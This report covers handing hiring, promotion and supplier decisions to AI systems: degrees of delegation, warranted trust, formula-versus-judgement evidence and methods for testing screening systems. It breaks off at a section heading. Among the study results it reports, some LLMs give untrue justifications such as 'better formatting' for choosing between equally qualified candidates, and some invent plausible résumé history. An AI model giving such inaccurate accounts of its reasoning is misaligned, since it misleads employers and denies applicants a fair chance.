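# Delegating hiring, promotion and supplier selection to AI systems: when trust is warranted

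## The decisions, the systems and the meaning of warranted trust

Organisations decide whom to interview, whom to promote and which bidder should get a contract. Many now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). Some use it to summarise paperwork that a person then reads, others let it score the candidates, and a few let it reject or select them. Delegating here means giving a system a task and limits on what it may decide or do. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) hold a software delegate to the same standard as a human one. It must do the task competently and stay within its authority.

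### Rules and discretion

A discretionary decision is one that the written rules do not settle, so whoever makes it must weigh evidence. If a hospital wants a ward manager with "leadership experience", for example, somebody has to decide whether six years of running the night shift without the title counts. Checking whether each applicant holds a required nursing licence is not discretionary, because any two careful clerks who consult the register will reach the same answer.

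Promotion has the same two layers. Payroll records show whether an engineer has spent the required two years in her grade, but the evidence about which of four eligible engineers is ready to run a team comes from reviews by managers with different standards. In purchasing, a city that needs road salt can reject late bids and take the cheapest of the rest. When it buys a payroll system, it has to judge whether a bidder's plan for moving the old data is credible, and the price is little help in judging that.

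Roy and colleagues also distinguish interpreting a rule from waiving it. A recruiter interprets a rule when accepting an unusual career as proof of the required experience, but waives it when accepting someone who lacks that experience. Many employers reserve the power to waive rules for a more senior person. Software that reads ordinary language can blur this distinction, because the employer's rules and the applicant's claims may both reach it as text.

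### Three kinds of system

Developers train a scoring model on past applications and their outcomes, and the model then gives each new applicant a number that estimates the chance of a particular outcome. The past records are an unreliable guide. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review built around 40 works on recruitment systems, observe that when a person did not apply for a job, the data do not show why. The person may have been uninterested or unsuitable, expected a rejection, or never seen the advertisement. Records of past hires also reflect recruiters' habits.

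A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and can read an application or a bid and write a score, a ranking or a set of reasons. It can work from the criteria and a written instruction, called the prompt, without an archive of the employer's earlier decisions. It also copes with wording that a keyword search would miss, but its mistakes are harder to spot. Zhao and Wei cite tests of résumé reading in which models followed the required format but got the contents wrong, and they warn that a model asked to complete a thin résumé may invent plausible history for the applicant.

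An AI agent is an LLM that can also act, for example by searching, sending messages or placing orders. Zhao and Wei use the term only for systems that track the state of a case, use tools and adapt their next step to what they find. Their definition excludes LLM modules that run in a fixed order, although developers sometimes call such systems agentic. An agent's ability to act introduces new kinds of error, such as merging two people's records, relying on an outdated web page or writing to a candidate nobody approved.

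### One application, from arrival to decision

Commercial products usually combine these techniques, and an invented example shows where each is used. Amina and 2,000 other people apply for a job as payroll manager at a large retailer.

Amina's chances begin to shift before she applies. An LLM turns the hiring manager's request into a list of criteria. If it records "retail background preferred" as a requirement, Amina is excluded because her experience is in hospitals. Next, software extracts her jobs, dates and qualifications from her résumé, and a search step pulls a pool of plausible candidates from the database. Zhao and Wei stress that errors in this search limit every later step, since even a perfect ranking cannot include someone who is missing from the pool.

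Next, a filter removes people who fail fixed conditions, such as having the right to work in the country. Amina's résumé doesn't say whether she has it. A poorly designed filter would reject her for this, when it should mark her status as unknown and request the information. A scoring model then ranks the remaining candidates, and an LLM may reread the top few dozen applications against each criterion, noting whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or is missing. An AI agent can then invite Amina to an interview or conduct it. In one large field experiment, an agent conducted interviews and human recruiters made the hiring decisions. Finally, a recruiter and the hiring manager choose from the shortlist. Months later, the retailer can measure an outcome, such as the new manager's job performance or whether they stayed.

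The model, criteria, prompt, cut-offs, permissions and human steps all shape the result, and together they make up the decision system. Roy and colleagues so treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system. Two employers using the same LLM can therefore have quite different grounds for relying on it.

### Five degrees of delegation

How much a system may do on its own is separate from how capable it is. An organisation can give it one of five degrees of authority.

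| Degree | What the system does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collects information | Gathers, extracts or summarises | Read and judge every case | Puts each bidder's delivery record on one sheet |
| 2. Scores | Gives each case a number or grade | Decide what the number is worth | Rates résumés against the job criteria |
| 3. Recommends | Proposes a choice | Accept or refuse the proposal | Names two of nine engineers for promotion |
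| 4. Decides unless overruled | Makes a choice that takes effect if nobody objects | Watch, and step in when needed | Sends rejections on Friday unless a recruiter stops them |
| 5. Decides alone | Makes a choice that takes effect with no review of the case | Set limits beforehand and check results afterwards | Reorders packaging from any approved supplier, up to a spending cap |

A simple cut-off score in a spreadsheet can be at the fifth degree, while an advanced agent that only searches the web is at the first. Zhao and Wei similarly grade automation, from simple extraction to agents that act, separately from permissions, which range from observing through recommending and preparing an action to executing it. They also record who makes the employment decision, because an agent that conducts interviews by itself may still leave the hiring to people. In 27 of their 40 works, the system's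 highest permission was to recommend; in two, it could execute. None of the 40 established that a system can safely hold final authority over an employment decision. Zhao and Wei chose the works for variety and did not sample the field, so this is a gap in the evidence they gathered and does not prove that such authority must fail.

The official degree and the real one can differ. Suppose the retailer's system only ranks the applications, and the recruiter has time to read 60 of them. On the organisation chart, this is the second or third degree. But for the more than 1,900 applicants whose files nobody opens, the system has decided alone. A recruiter can overrule only what she sees. Roy and colleagues make the same point about screening tools, which affect which applications get attention, and how a candidate looks on paper, before any human review. Even the 60 may not get a fresh judgement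 because of automation bias, people's tendency to follow a system's recommendation when their own evidence contradicts it. To find the real degree, an organisation can ask what happens to a low-scoring file if nobody does anything.

### How common the practice is

Nobody has a good count of the employers that let AI make hiring, promotion or supplier decisions. Official surveys measure the use of AI for any business purpose, which sets an upper limit on the share that do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17% and 20% of American businesses from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Since November 2025 the survey question has covered AI use "in any business function"; before that, it covered use in producing goods or services.

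*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the same survey. Among firms that used AI, the most common uses were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Sourcing, the function closest to supplier selection, was among the least likely to use it. Only about a tenth of the businesses in the sample responded, so these figures call for some caution. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, as did 49% of those with 250 or more.

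*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports how often 1,725 survey respondents used AI for human resources purposes. About 36% did so every week or every day, and 26% never did. These figures describe individuals' habits, which may involve no more than drafting a job advertisement with a chatbot.

Some sources give much higher figures. SelectSoftware Reviews, a website about business software, reports that "nearly 90% of companies" worldwide use AI recruitment tools. Wetherby (2026), in *AI Recruitment Statistics & Trends 2026 (Global Data)*, lists 87% and 88% of companies and then, for 2025, 39% of organisations, without reconciling them. The share of firms that use AI in hiring cannot exceed the share that use it at all, and even surveys of senior executives, which the ONS cites as producing unusually high estimates, put the share of American firms using any AI technology at 78%. Large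 employers use AI more and also hire more people, so the average applicant is more likely to encounter it than the average firm is to use it, but this does not support a claim about 90% of companies.

The polls are weakest on the question that matters most here, which is how often AI decides on candidates with little or no human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 poll in which 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports another in which 65% said AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them. The questions were different, but the gap is tenfold, so the two figures are weak evidence of actual practice.

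### What makes trust warranted

Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would show only that employers had bought the systems. Whether employers should rely on them depends on how well their trust matches what the systems can do, a problem researchers studied in cockpits and factories long before LLMs.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, without fully determining it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when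 operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

They add two refinements that apply well to personnel work. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If a recruiter relies equally on a good tool and a mediocre one, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A recruiter might sensibly rely on a system to extract employment dates but not to judge leadership, and rely on it less for a while after the company that sells or runs it replaces the model.

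Trust can still be calibrated by luck. A manager may trust a sound system because the sales presentation was good. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore ask what causes the trust. They begin with a contract, an explicit statement of what the system is supposed to do and in what context. A system is trustworthy under that contract if it can fulfil it, and trust is warranted only if this capability causes the trust. The test is to imagine changing the capability and nothing else. If a purchasing team would still trust a supplier-ranking tool after someone secretly scrambled its rankings, the trust has some other cause, perhaps a polished screen. Jacovi and colleagues propose running this test as an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again.

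An organisation can combine the two accounts into a working definition. Trust in a system is warranted when reliance on it matches what evidence has shown it can do for the specific decision and conditions involved.

Users' confidence in an AI system is poor evidence that their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate, and an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust models without good grounds.

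High scores on general benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are also not enough to warrant trust. A test result warrants trust only if the test cases resemble the real ones, the real ones do not drift over time, and the score measures what the contract promises. A mathematics or programming test does not resemble the task of ranking payroll managers, and its score does not measure how well a system performs that task. The system's configuration also matters, and a general benchmark score gives no information about the two effects that Roy and colleagues found when they tested four LLMs on 210 résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and when a model compared candidates, the order in which it saw them affected its choice.

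Even for the right task, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is correct half the time, no better than a coin flip, but whose errors follow a pattern that users can see. Users could reasonably trust it on the cases it handles well. If a system has high average accuracy but no visible pattern to its errors, users can't tell which files to reread. The accuracy figure also needs to be compared with the human baseline, the measured performance of the process that the system would replace or assist. Human screeners make mistakes and discriminate, as documented in field studies in the United States and India that Roy and colleagues cite.

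### Reliable, and answerable

Everyday talk of trusting a system mixes two expectations, which the sociologist Bernard Barber separated in 1983 in definitions that Lee and See cite. One is that someone will perform a role competently, and the other is that they will honour a duty to put other people's interests before their own. People look for both in a good recruiter, whereas software can offer only competence. An employer can test whether a ranking is reliable, but people and organisations must bear the duty to explain, correct or compensate for a wrong rejection.

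The risks also fall on different people. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a loan officer who relies on an automated credit score risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks losing a loan she deserved. Amina is in the applicant's position. The retailer may have excellent evidence that its system picks good payroll managers on average, but she cannot learn from that evidence who will reopen her file if the system misread it. Naming a responsible manager, in turn, does not make the system's rankings more accurate. People can also dispute who is accountable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued the company that makes the screening software, not the employers that had turned him down.

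## Choosing which part of a decision to hand over

Decisions about people and suppliers usually have five parts: gathering evidence, extracting facts from it, combining those facts into a judgement, choosing, and granting exceptions. An organisation can delegate each part separately and to a different degree. This is useful because a system that is good at one part can be poor at another.

### The five parts

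In the retailer's search for a payroll manager, gathering evidence means collecting applications, references and test results. Extraction means establishing from these that Amina ran a hospital's payroll for four years, and combining means weighing that against her lack of retail experience. Choosing means deciding who gets an interview, which also depends on the other candidates and the number of places. Making an exception means waiving a requirement, such as a certificate that Amina does not hold.

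Zhao and Wei observe that "matching" covers several decisions with different inputs, users and consequences of error. An employer that buys a single match score delegates both extracting facts from the résumé and combining them into a score. When the score is wrong, the employer can't tell whether the system misread the résumé or weighed the facts badly.

Roy and colleagues found problems at both the extraction and the choosing stage. They deleted evidence of three required qualifications from résumés and asked four LLMs to mark whether each qualification was present. The weakest model detected 26% of the deletions and the strongest 87%, although all four reliably detected added preferred qualifications. At the choosing stage, the score out of 100 that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that changes models but keeps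 its old cut-off may shortlist different people. For a software job, the average score one model gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the deletions, yet it still shortlisted every version of the résumé.

*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an undergraduate research programme that divided its application review between fixed rules and an LLM. The rules came first and included a minimum grade average of 3.2 and a statement of at least 450 words. The LLM then scored each remaining application from 0 to 3 on six criteria, for a maximum total of 18. The scoring guide originally used phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm", but after seeing the model's output, the developers rewrote it to describe the behaviour that earns each score.

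Exceptions belong with a named person even if the system does everything else, although managers' exceptions have a mixed record of their own.

### Formula against impression

Psychologists have studied the combining step for decades. A formula multiplies each candidate's score on each criterion by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights can be simple, even equal across criteria, as long as they are the same for every candidate. Someone who judges by impression looks at the same evidence and forms an overall judgment, often in discussion with a committee.

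*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies that compared combining data by formula with combining it by human judgement. It measured predictive validity, the correlation between each method's predictions and what later happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Later outcome | By formula | By impression | By formula, strictest estimate |
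|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance (9 samples) | .44 | .28 | .40 |
| Advancement (5 samples) | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training (2 samples) | .31 | .16 | .31 |

Weights fitted to one group of people usually predict less well for the next, and the last column allows for this. For job performance, the formula's advantage over impression is more than 50% on the main estimate and remains under the strictest one. The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information than the formula used.

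The usual explanation is inconsistency. A manager may give past results great weight for one candidate and little for the next. Researchers can estimate the average weights a decision-maker uses and apply them uniformly. Kuncel and colleagues report that this model consistently predicts better than the decision-maker it is based on. They also cite research finding that experts' departures from a good formula typically add little or no predictive power.

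The evidence is weaker for promotion than for hiring because the formula's advantage in predicting advancement disappears under the strictest estimate. Many of the samples were also small. Impressions predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 graduate students. Faculty ratings of those students correlated .74 with later achievement, compared with .54 for the formula. Even a formula whose predictions correlate .44 with outcomes will be wrong about many individuals.

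### What this implies for LLMs

These studies compared people with formulas that had fixed, visible weights. An LLM asked for an overall rating has no such weights for an employer to read or set, so the studies do not show that an LLM will beat a recruiter.

An LLM may still be consistent. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, score 172,800 pairings of artificial freelancer profiles and project descriptions. A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in its scores. When they repeated the scoring three times, only 2.48% of pairings got different scores.

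But no employer had chosen those weights. The model took off up to 1.2 points out of 10 for having no history on the freelance platform, and it marked people down for charging less than the client offered, sometimes explaining that a low rate suggested inexperience. It penalised inexperience more heavily when the client was a large firm, and slightly less when the freelancer had an Arabic man's name. The study did not compare the scores with recruiters' judgements or with later performance, so it is evidence that the scoring is consistent, but not that it predicts how well people will do the work.

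An employer's failure to state its priorities matters most when criteria conflict. Suppose Amina scores 3 for payroll knowledge and 1 for leading a team, while another candidate scores 2 and 3. Amina wins by 2.4 to 2.3 if payroll knowledge carries 70% of the weight, but loses by 2.0 to 2.5 if the criteria are weighted equally. The criteria alone do not determine who is better, but an LLM asked for the better candidate will probably name one anyway.

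In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs to compare short answers to simple tasks. They gave the models the correct result on every criterion and told them to declare no winner if each answer was better on something. The models made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on some. When the criteria conflicted, however, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Whenever a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it had picked the one that won on more criteria, which the instructions had banned as a way to decide. In a similar test, models with step-by-step reasoning switched on almost always followed the instructions. But reasoning cannot supply a priority that the employer left out. Given full text and no trade-off rule, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol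 failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

An employer should therefore usually ask the LLM to grade each criterion separately, citing the supporting passage, and let ordinary software add up the grades using written weights. The exact weights may matter less than the wording of the criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that, once an LLM had judged each criterion, more elaborate ways of combining the results brought no consistent improvement. Essential criteria need different treatment, because a good total can hide a failure on one of them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which equal weights favour a wrong answer about the capital of France because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Both papers evaluated texts rather than job candidates, but an employer can avoid the same mistake by making essential requirements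 pass-or-fail before adding up the grades. The evidence for using a formula also comes from tests, interviews and work exercises, so a formula that relies on an LLM's reading of résumés should be tested separately.

How closely matched the candidates are also matters. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the clearly better-qualified of two résumés more than 90% of the time, but that models struggled as the résumés became more similar. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), none of the nine LLMs that played a human resources manager rated any candidate "Not Recommended". Those are last year's models, and newer ones may be better at rejecting candidates. An employer could have a system sort the clear cases and people judge the close ones, after checking that people judge close cases better than the system does.

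### Six questions about a decision

Whether a part is suitable for delegation depends on the decision as much as on the system. Six questions cover most of what matters.

An organisation should ask whether it can state its criteria, because the system will fill any gaps with criteria the organisation didn't choose. It should also ask when it will see the outcome, since it can't learn whether the system works until then. *Decision Traces* (2026) reports that hiring platforms typically analyse résumés without linking them to later performance. Handing over more decisions increases the saving and speeds up learning, but it also repeats any error more often.

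The other three questions are whether the organisation can reverse a mistake, who bears the consequences, and whether anyone would notice it. Managers soon notice a bad hire, but almost nobody notices a good applicant whom the system turned away, because the employer never sees her work. To find such errors, the employer has to check for them, for example by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications. The answers below describe typical cases and may differ for a particular employer.

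| Question | Screening hourly workers | Promoting a senior manager | Choosing a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the organisation state the criteria? | Mostly: availability, licences, experience | Partly: past results are on record, but people disagree about readiness for a bigger role | Mostly for price and certification, less for the quality of a plan |
| When does the outcome appear? | Within weeks or months | After a year or more, mixed with luck and the team's work | At each delivery for routine goods, after years for a complex system |
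| How many decisions are there? | Hundreds or thousands a year | A few a year | Many small orders, few major contracts |
| Can it reverse an error? | Often for a bad hire, seldom for a rejected applicant who has moved on | With difficulty, and a rival who lost out may leave | Depends on the contract and the cost of switching |
| Who bears the error? | The rejected applicant, and the employer if the hire is poor | The team, the rival and the employer | The buyer, its customers and the losing bidder |
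| Would anyone notice? | A bad hire, yes; a wrong rejection, hardly ever | Colleagues notice a poor promotion, but nobody sees how the rival would have done | Late deliveries, yes; a better losing bid, only if someone checks |
| Parts worth considering for delegation | Gathering, extraction and scoring; rejection only after testing and with checks on rejected files | Gathering and extraction, with a formula as a starting point | Gathering, extraction and scoring; choice for small repeat orders |

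Hourly hiring is the best candidate for automation on the first three questions. It does less well on the last three, because errors mostly affect people the employer will never hear from. Some laws also restrict fully automated decisions.

### Who should have the final say

Even a good system can make the people around it work less hard. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this mathematically. In the model, an employer gives the final say to either a manager or an AI. One option, such as one applicant, is best for the employer and worth B. Another is the manager's favourite, and is worth only a fraction of that, αB, to the employer. If α is close to 1, the manager wants nearly the same thing as the employer.

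The AI identifies the employer's best option with probability E. The manager learns about the options with probability e, which rises with her effort. Whoever has the final say chooses if they know enough, and otherwise follows the other's recommendation. The employer can therefore expect:

- if the manager decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- if the AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose the best applicant is worth 100 to the employer and the manager's favourite is worth 90, so α is 0.9. The AI succeeds 60% of the time, while the manager succeeds 80% of the time if she has the final say and 30% if she doesn't. If whoever has the final say fails, the other's choice is used. Letting the manager decide yields 72 + 12 = 84, and letting the AI decide yields 60 + 10.8 = 70.8, so the manager should decide even though the AI would serve the employer's interests more exactly. If α is 0.5 instead, the totals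 are 52 and 66, and the AI should decide.

A manager puts in less effort when she doesn't have the final say, because her work then counts only when the AI fails. If the AI fails 40% of the time, her research helps her in at most 40% of cases. A more accurate AI lowers that share. It also gives her less reason to do research when she does have the final say, because the AI's suggestion is a better fallback.

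This is why a more accurate system can leave the employer worse off. In the simplest version of the model, when the AI decides, the manager's chance of success equals the AI's chance of failure. If α is 0.9, an employer with no AI gets 90. If the AI succeeds half the time, so does the manager, and the employer gets 50 + 22.5 = 72.5. The employer does better with the AI only if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

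Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this. A "replacement" AI is good enough to decide, and an "augmentation" AI helps a manager who keeps the final say and stays motivated to work. The other two types are deliberately imperfect. An "unreliable" AI decides but fails often enough to keep people alert, and an "antagonistic" AI makes suggestions the manager dislikes, so that she works to find a better option. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, applies the antagonistic type to managers who prefer applicants like themselves. An unbiased AI may push them to read every application in order to argue for their favourites. Letting the AI overrule them would stop the favouritism but leave them little reason to read the applications.

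The model is theoretical and uses no data, so its numbers illustrate a mechanism rather than predict a result. It also assumes that the AI makes no recommendation when it has no answer, which leaves the manager free to step in, but LLMs often give every file a confident score. Employers can apply the finding without buying worse software. They should test the manager and the system together, because the system's accuracy alone does not show how well the two will perform together.

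### A break-even calculation

An employer can estimate the money at stake in letting a machine read applications. Suppose the employer receives 10,000 applications, and each costs $6 to read by hand and $0.50 by machine. Using the machine saves $55,000. If losing a good hire costs $5,500, because the employer ends up with someone less productive, the saving is gone once the machine loses ten more good hires than human readers would.

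The break-even number counts only the good hires lost beyond those human readers would also lose. It equals the net saving (the number of applications times the saving on each, minus any fixed costs) divided by the cost of one lost good hire. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Saving | Extra losses that cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $55,000 | 10 |
| Losing a good hire costs $22,000 | $55,000 | 2.5 |
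| Recruiters also read 20% of the files | $43,000 | 7.8 |
| Testing and monitoring cost $30,000 | $25,000 | 4.5 |
| Only 500 applications arrive | $2,750 | 0.5 |

With 500 applications and $30,000 of testing, the system loses money even if it makes no mistakes. Small employers may be tempted to skip the testing, but then they can't know how many good candidates they are losing. If the system picks better people than the recruiters did, the employer benefits from both the better hires and the recruiters' saved time.

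A loss of ten good hires is hard to detect. The employer might hire 200 people from the 10,000 and find that 140 turn out well under the old process and 130 under the new one. A gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the two processes were equally good.

The calculation also leaves out the applicants' losses. If the system wrongly rejects 200 qualified people but the employer fills the jobs with others who are just as good, the employer loses nothing, even though the 200 have lost a fair chance at the job.

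### What no criterion captures

Many experienced managers would object that they need discretion to account for things that no list of criteria captures. A manager may know, for example, that a candidate held a failing team together, or that a supplier's best engineer has just left. Athey and colleagues accept that a hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that are not in the résumé, and that a system cannot use unrecorded information.

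But unstated criteria also hide favouritism. A manager who says that someone "isn't quite ready" may be describing a real weakness or a preference for people like himself, and nobody else can tell which. A hiring manager in the same paper may want to discriminate by race or gender. The research on experts' departures from formulas also counts against the objection. If managers' private knowledge were usually decisive, their judgements should predict performance better than the formula does, but on average they predict it worse.

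A related argument is that people adapt when jobs change, while formulas do not. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of managers' work have stayed stable for decades, and that a weighted sum still predicts well when its weights are somewhat inaccurate. If a job did change suddenly, experts could set new weights and apply them to everyone.

The objection is strongest for rare and complex jobs, where there are few past cases to learn from and little evidence that formulas work. Handing the whole judgement to an LLM doesn't answer the objection, because the model also lacks the manager's private knowledge and may add unstated preferences of its own.

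A workable compromise is to turn private knowledge into evidence that others can check. The manager who knows about the failing team can write down what the candidate did and who saw it, and the organisation can then score it like any other evidence. Kuncel and colleagues suggest starting from the formula's result, limiting adjustments to it, and recording the reason for each. For rare jobs, they propose that experts predict specific behaviour, for example that a candidate will keep her senior staff through the first year. Over several appointments, the organisation can then find out whose predictions come true.

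## Testing whether the system selects better people

An employer that delegates part of its hiring to a system needs to know whether the resulting hires do better than the people its recruiters would have picked. The usual measure is predictive validity, the correlation Kuncel and colleagues used to compare formulas with impressions, but it is hard to estimate for a new system.

### How well people predict performance

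To see what a given validity means in practice, take everyone who scores in the top half. If the scores had no connection with performance, 50% of them would also be in the top half of performers. A validity of 0.2 raises that share to about 56%, and a validity of 0.3 raises it to about 60%. (These figures, and the other calculations below, assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.)

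*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research on how well common methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a guide, had the highest validity, at 0.42. Validity was 0.33 for work sample tests, 0.31 for cognitive ability tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

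The human baseline therefore depends heavily on how the humans choose. A system with a validity of 0.3 would do better than a manager who chats to each candidate for half an hour, but worse than a well-run structured interview. An employer that relies on unstructured interviews should include a structured one in the comparison, since it may gain more from structuring its interviews than from buying software.

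### Why validity is hard to measure

Employers often have a poor measure of how well their choices turned out. Supervisors' ratings depend partly on the supervisor, and a manager who championed a candidate may later rate her generously. Retention is easier to count, but people also stay in jobs they do badly. The weakest measure is whether recruiters hired the person, because a system that matches past hiring decisions will also reproduce the recruiters' mistakes. Castleman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that most existing tests of these tools rely on human ratings or earlier hiring decisions.

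Employers also can't see how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose a retailer hired 200 shop staff from 2,000 applicants, and a new system would have chosen 80 of the same people and 120 others. The retailer knows how the 80 performed but not how the 120 would have, and those 120 are the people on whom the system and the recruiters disagree. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Adding more years of records doesn't solve it, because every year's records lack outcomes for the applicants who were rejected.

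The people an employer hires also vary less than the people who apply, which makes a score look less useful than it is. If a score has a correlation of 0.3 with job performance among all applicants and the employer hires the top 10% on that score, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.13. Everyone hired has a high score, so differences in score can explain little of the difference in their performance.

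Measuring validity only among the people hired can bias a comparison between recruiters and a system. Suppose both have a validity of 0.3 among all applicants, their scores correlate at 0.4, and the recruiters' scores decided who got the jobs. Among the people hired, the recruiters' validity will appear to be 0.13 and the system's about 0.22. The system looks much better only because nobody used its scores to hire. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how scores varied among all applicants, but it is easy to overcorrect. Sackett and colleagues lowered many long-accepted estimates because earlier researchers had corrected too much.

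### Four ways to test a system

Employers and researchers can test a system in four main ways, each of which supports a different claim. The table lists them from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What the employer does | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs | Writes pairs of applications in which one is better by design, and sees which the system prefers | The system notices the stated qualifications and uses them |
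| Past cases | Has the system score old applications and compares the scores with what happened to the people hired | Among people the old process hired, those with higher scores did better |
| Silent running | Has the system score current applicants while recruiters decide without seeing the scores | The scores predicted outcomes that nobody yet knew, better or worse than recruiters' own scores did |
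| Random assignment | Sends some applicants through the new process and some through the old, by lot | The new process caused a difference of this size, for this job and this outcome |

The cheaper tests are worth running first, because a system that fails to detect a missing nursing licence can be rejected without a year-long trial. But a vendor that has results only from constructed pairs hasn't shown that its clients make better hires.

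### Constructed pairs

Castleman and colleagues built their pairs from 186 job advertisements, mostly for technology and sales jobs. An LLM sorted each advertisement's qualifications into required and preferred, then wrote a résumé that met every requirement and no more. It produced weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding up to three preferred ones. The stronger candidate in each pair has every qualification the weaker one has and at least one more, so the right answer doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the criteria.

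The researchers used two LLMs to write the résumés, in case the models they were testing favoured their own prose, and checked a sample by hand. Nine LLMs then had to pick the better candidate in each pair or abstain. In 4,448 of the 6,809 pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, so the right response was to abstain.

The first three columns of figures below show how often each model picked the better candidate when the two differed by one, two or three qualifications. The ends of each range are the results for résumés written by the two LLMs. The last two columns cover software engineering jobs only.

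| Model | One | Two | Three | Real résumés | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 90% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 81% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 83% | 90% |
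| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 43% | 96% |

The column for a single difference matters most in practice because, when thousands of people apply for one job, many of those near the cut-off will differ by about that much. Even the best model failed to pick the better candidate in roughly one such pair in ten.

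For seven of the nine models, though, at least 88% of the errors were abstentions, in which the model declined to choose a candidate. An abstention takes some of a recruiter's time, but choosing the weaker candidate denies the stronger one a fair chance. Only Llama 3.1 8B made more wrong choices than abstentions, with wrong choices accounting for 65% of its errors. Forbidding abstention, as many ranking tools do, can therefore make errors more harmful by turning abstentions into wrong choices.

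Evaluators also have to judge abstention both on pairs of equal candidates and on pairs where one candidate is clearly better. Llama 3.3 70B did very well on equal pairs, but it abstained so readily that it also failed to choose in many cases where one candidate was clearly better. Gemma 3 12B usually found the better candidate, but it also picked a winner in most of the equal pairs. Some models acknowledged that two candidates were equally qualified and then justified a choice with an untrue reason, such as "better formatting" on a résumé formatted much like the other.

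For the column on real résumés, the researchers took a small number that software engineers had posted on Reddit and added whatever was needed to meet the job's requirements. They then altered these résumés in the same way. On average, the nine models' share of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower than with the artificial résumés for the same occupation, but Gemini 2.0 Flash held steady while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72% to 43%. Results for nurse practitioners were 6 points lower than for software engineers. Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69% after a person rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning.

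Some of the errors are debatable. In one pair, the advertisement asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", and the stronger résumé listed a computer science degree while the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which the test counted as an error. But if the second candidate had enough experience, both met the requirement equally. In another pair, the stronger résumé differed by a sentence claiming "technical curiosity", which many recruiters would also ignore. An employer that writes its own pairs should have two or three experienced recruiters answer them first, and drop the pairs on which they disagree.

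All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the models on sale now. The method is more useful, because an employer can build pairs from its own vacancies, which no model will have seen in training, and run them again whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor changes the model. The method can't show whether the advertised qualifications are related to doing the job well, so a system could get every pair right and still choose poor employees.

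### Past cases

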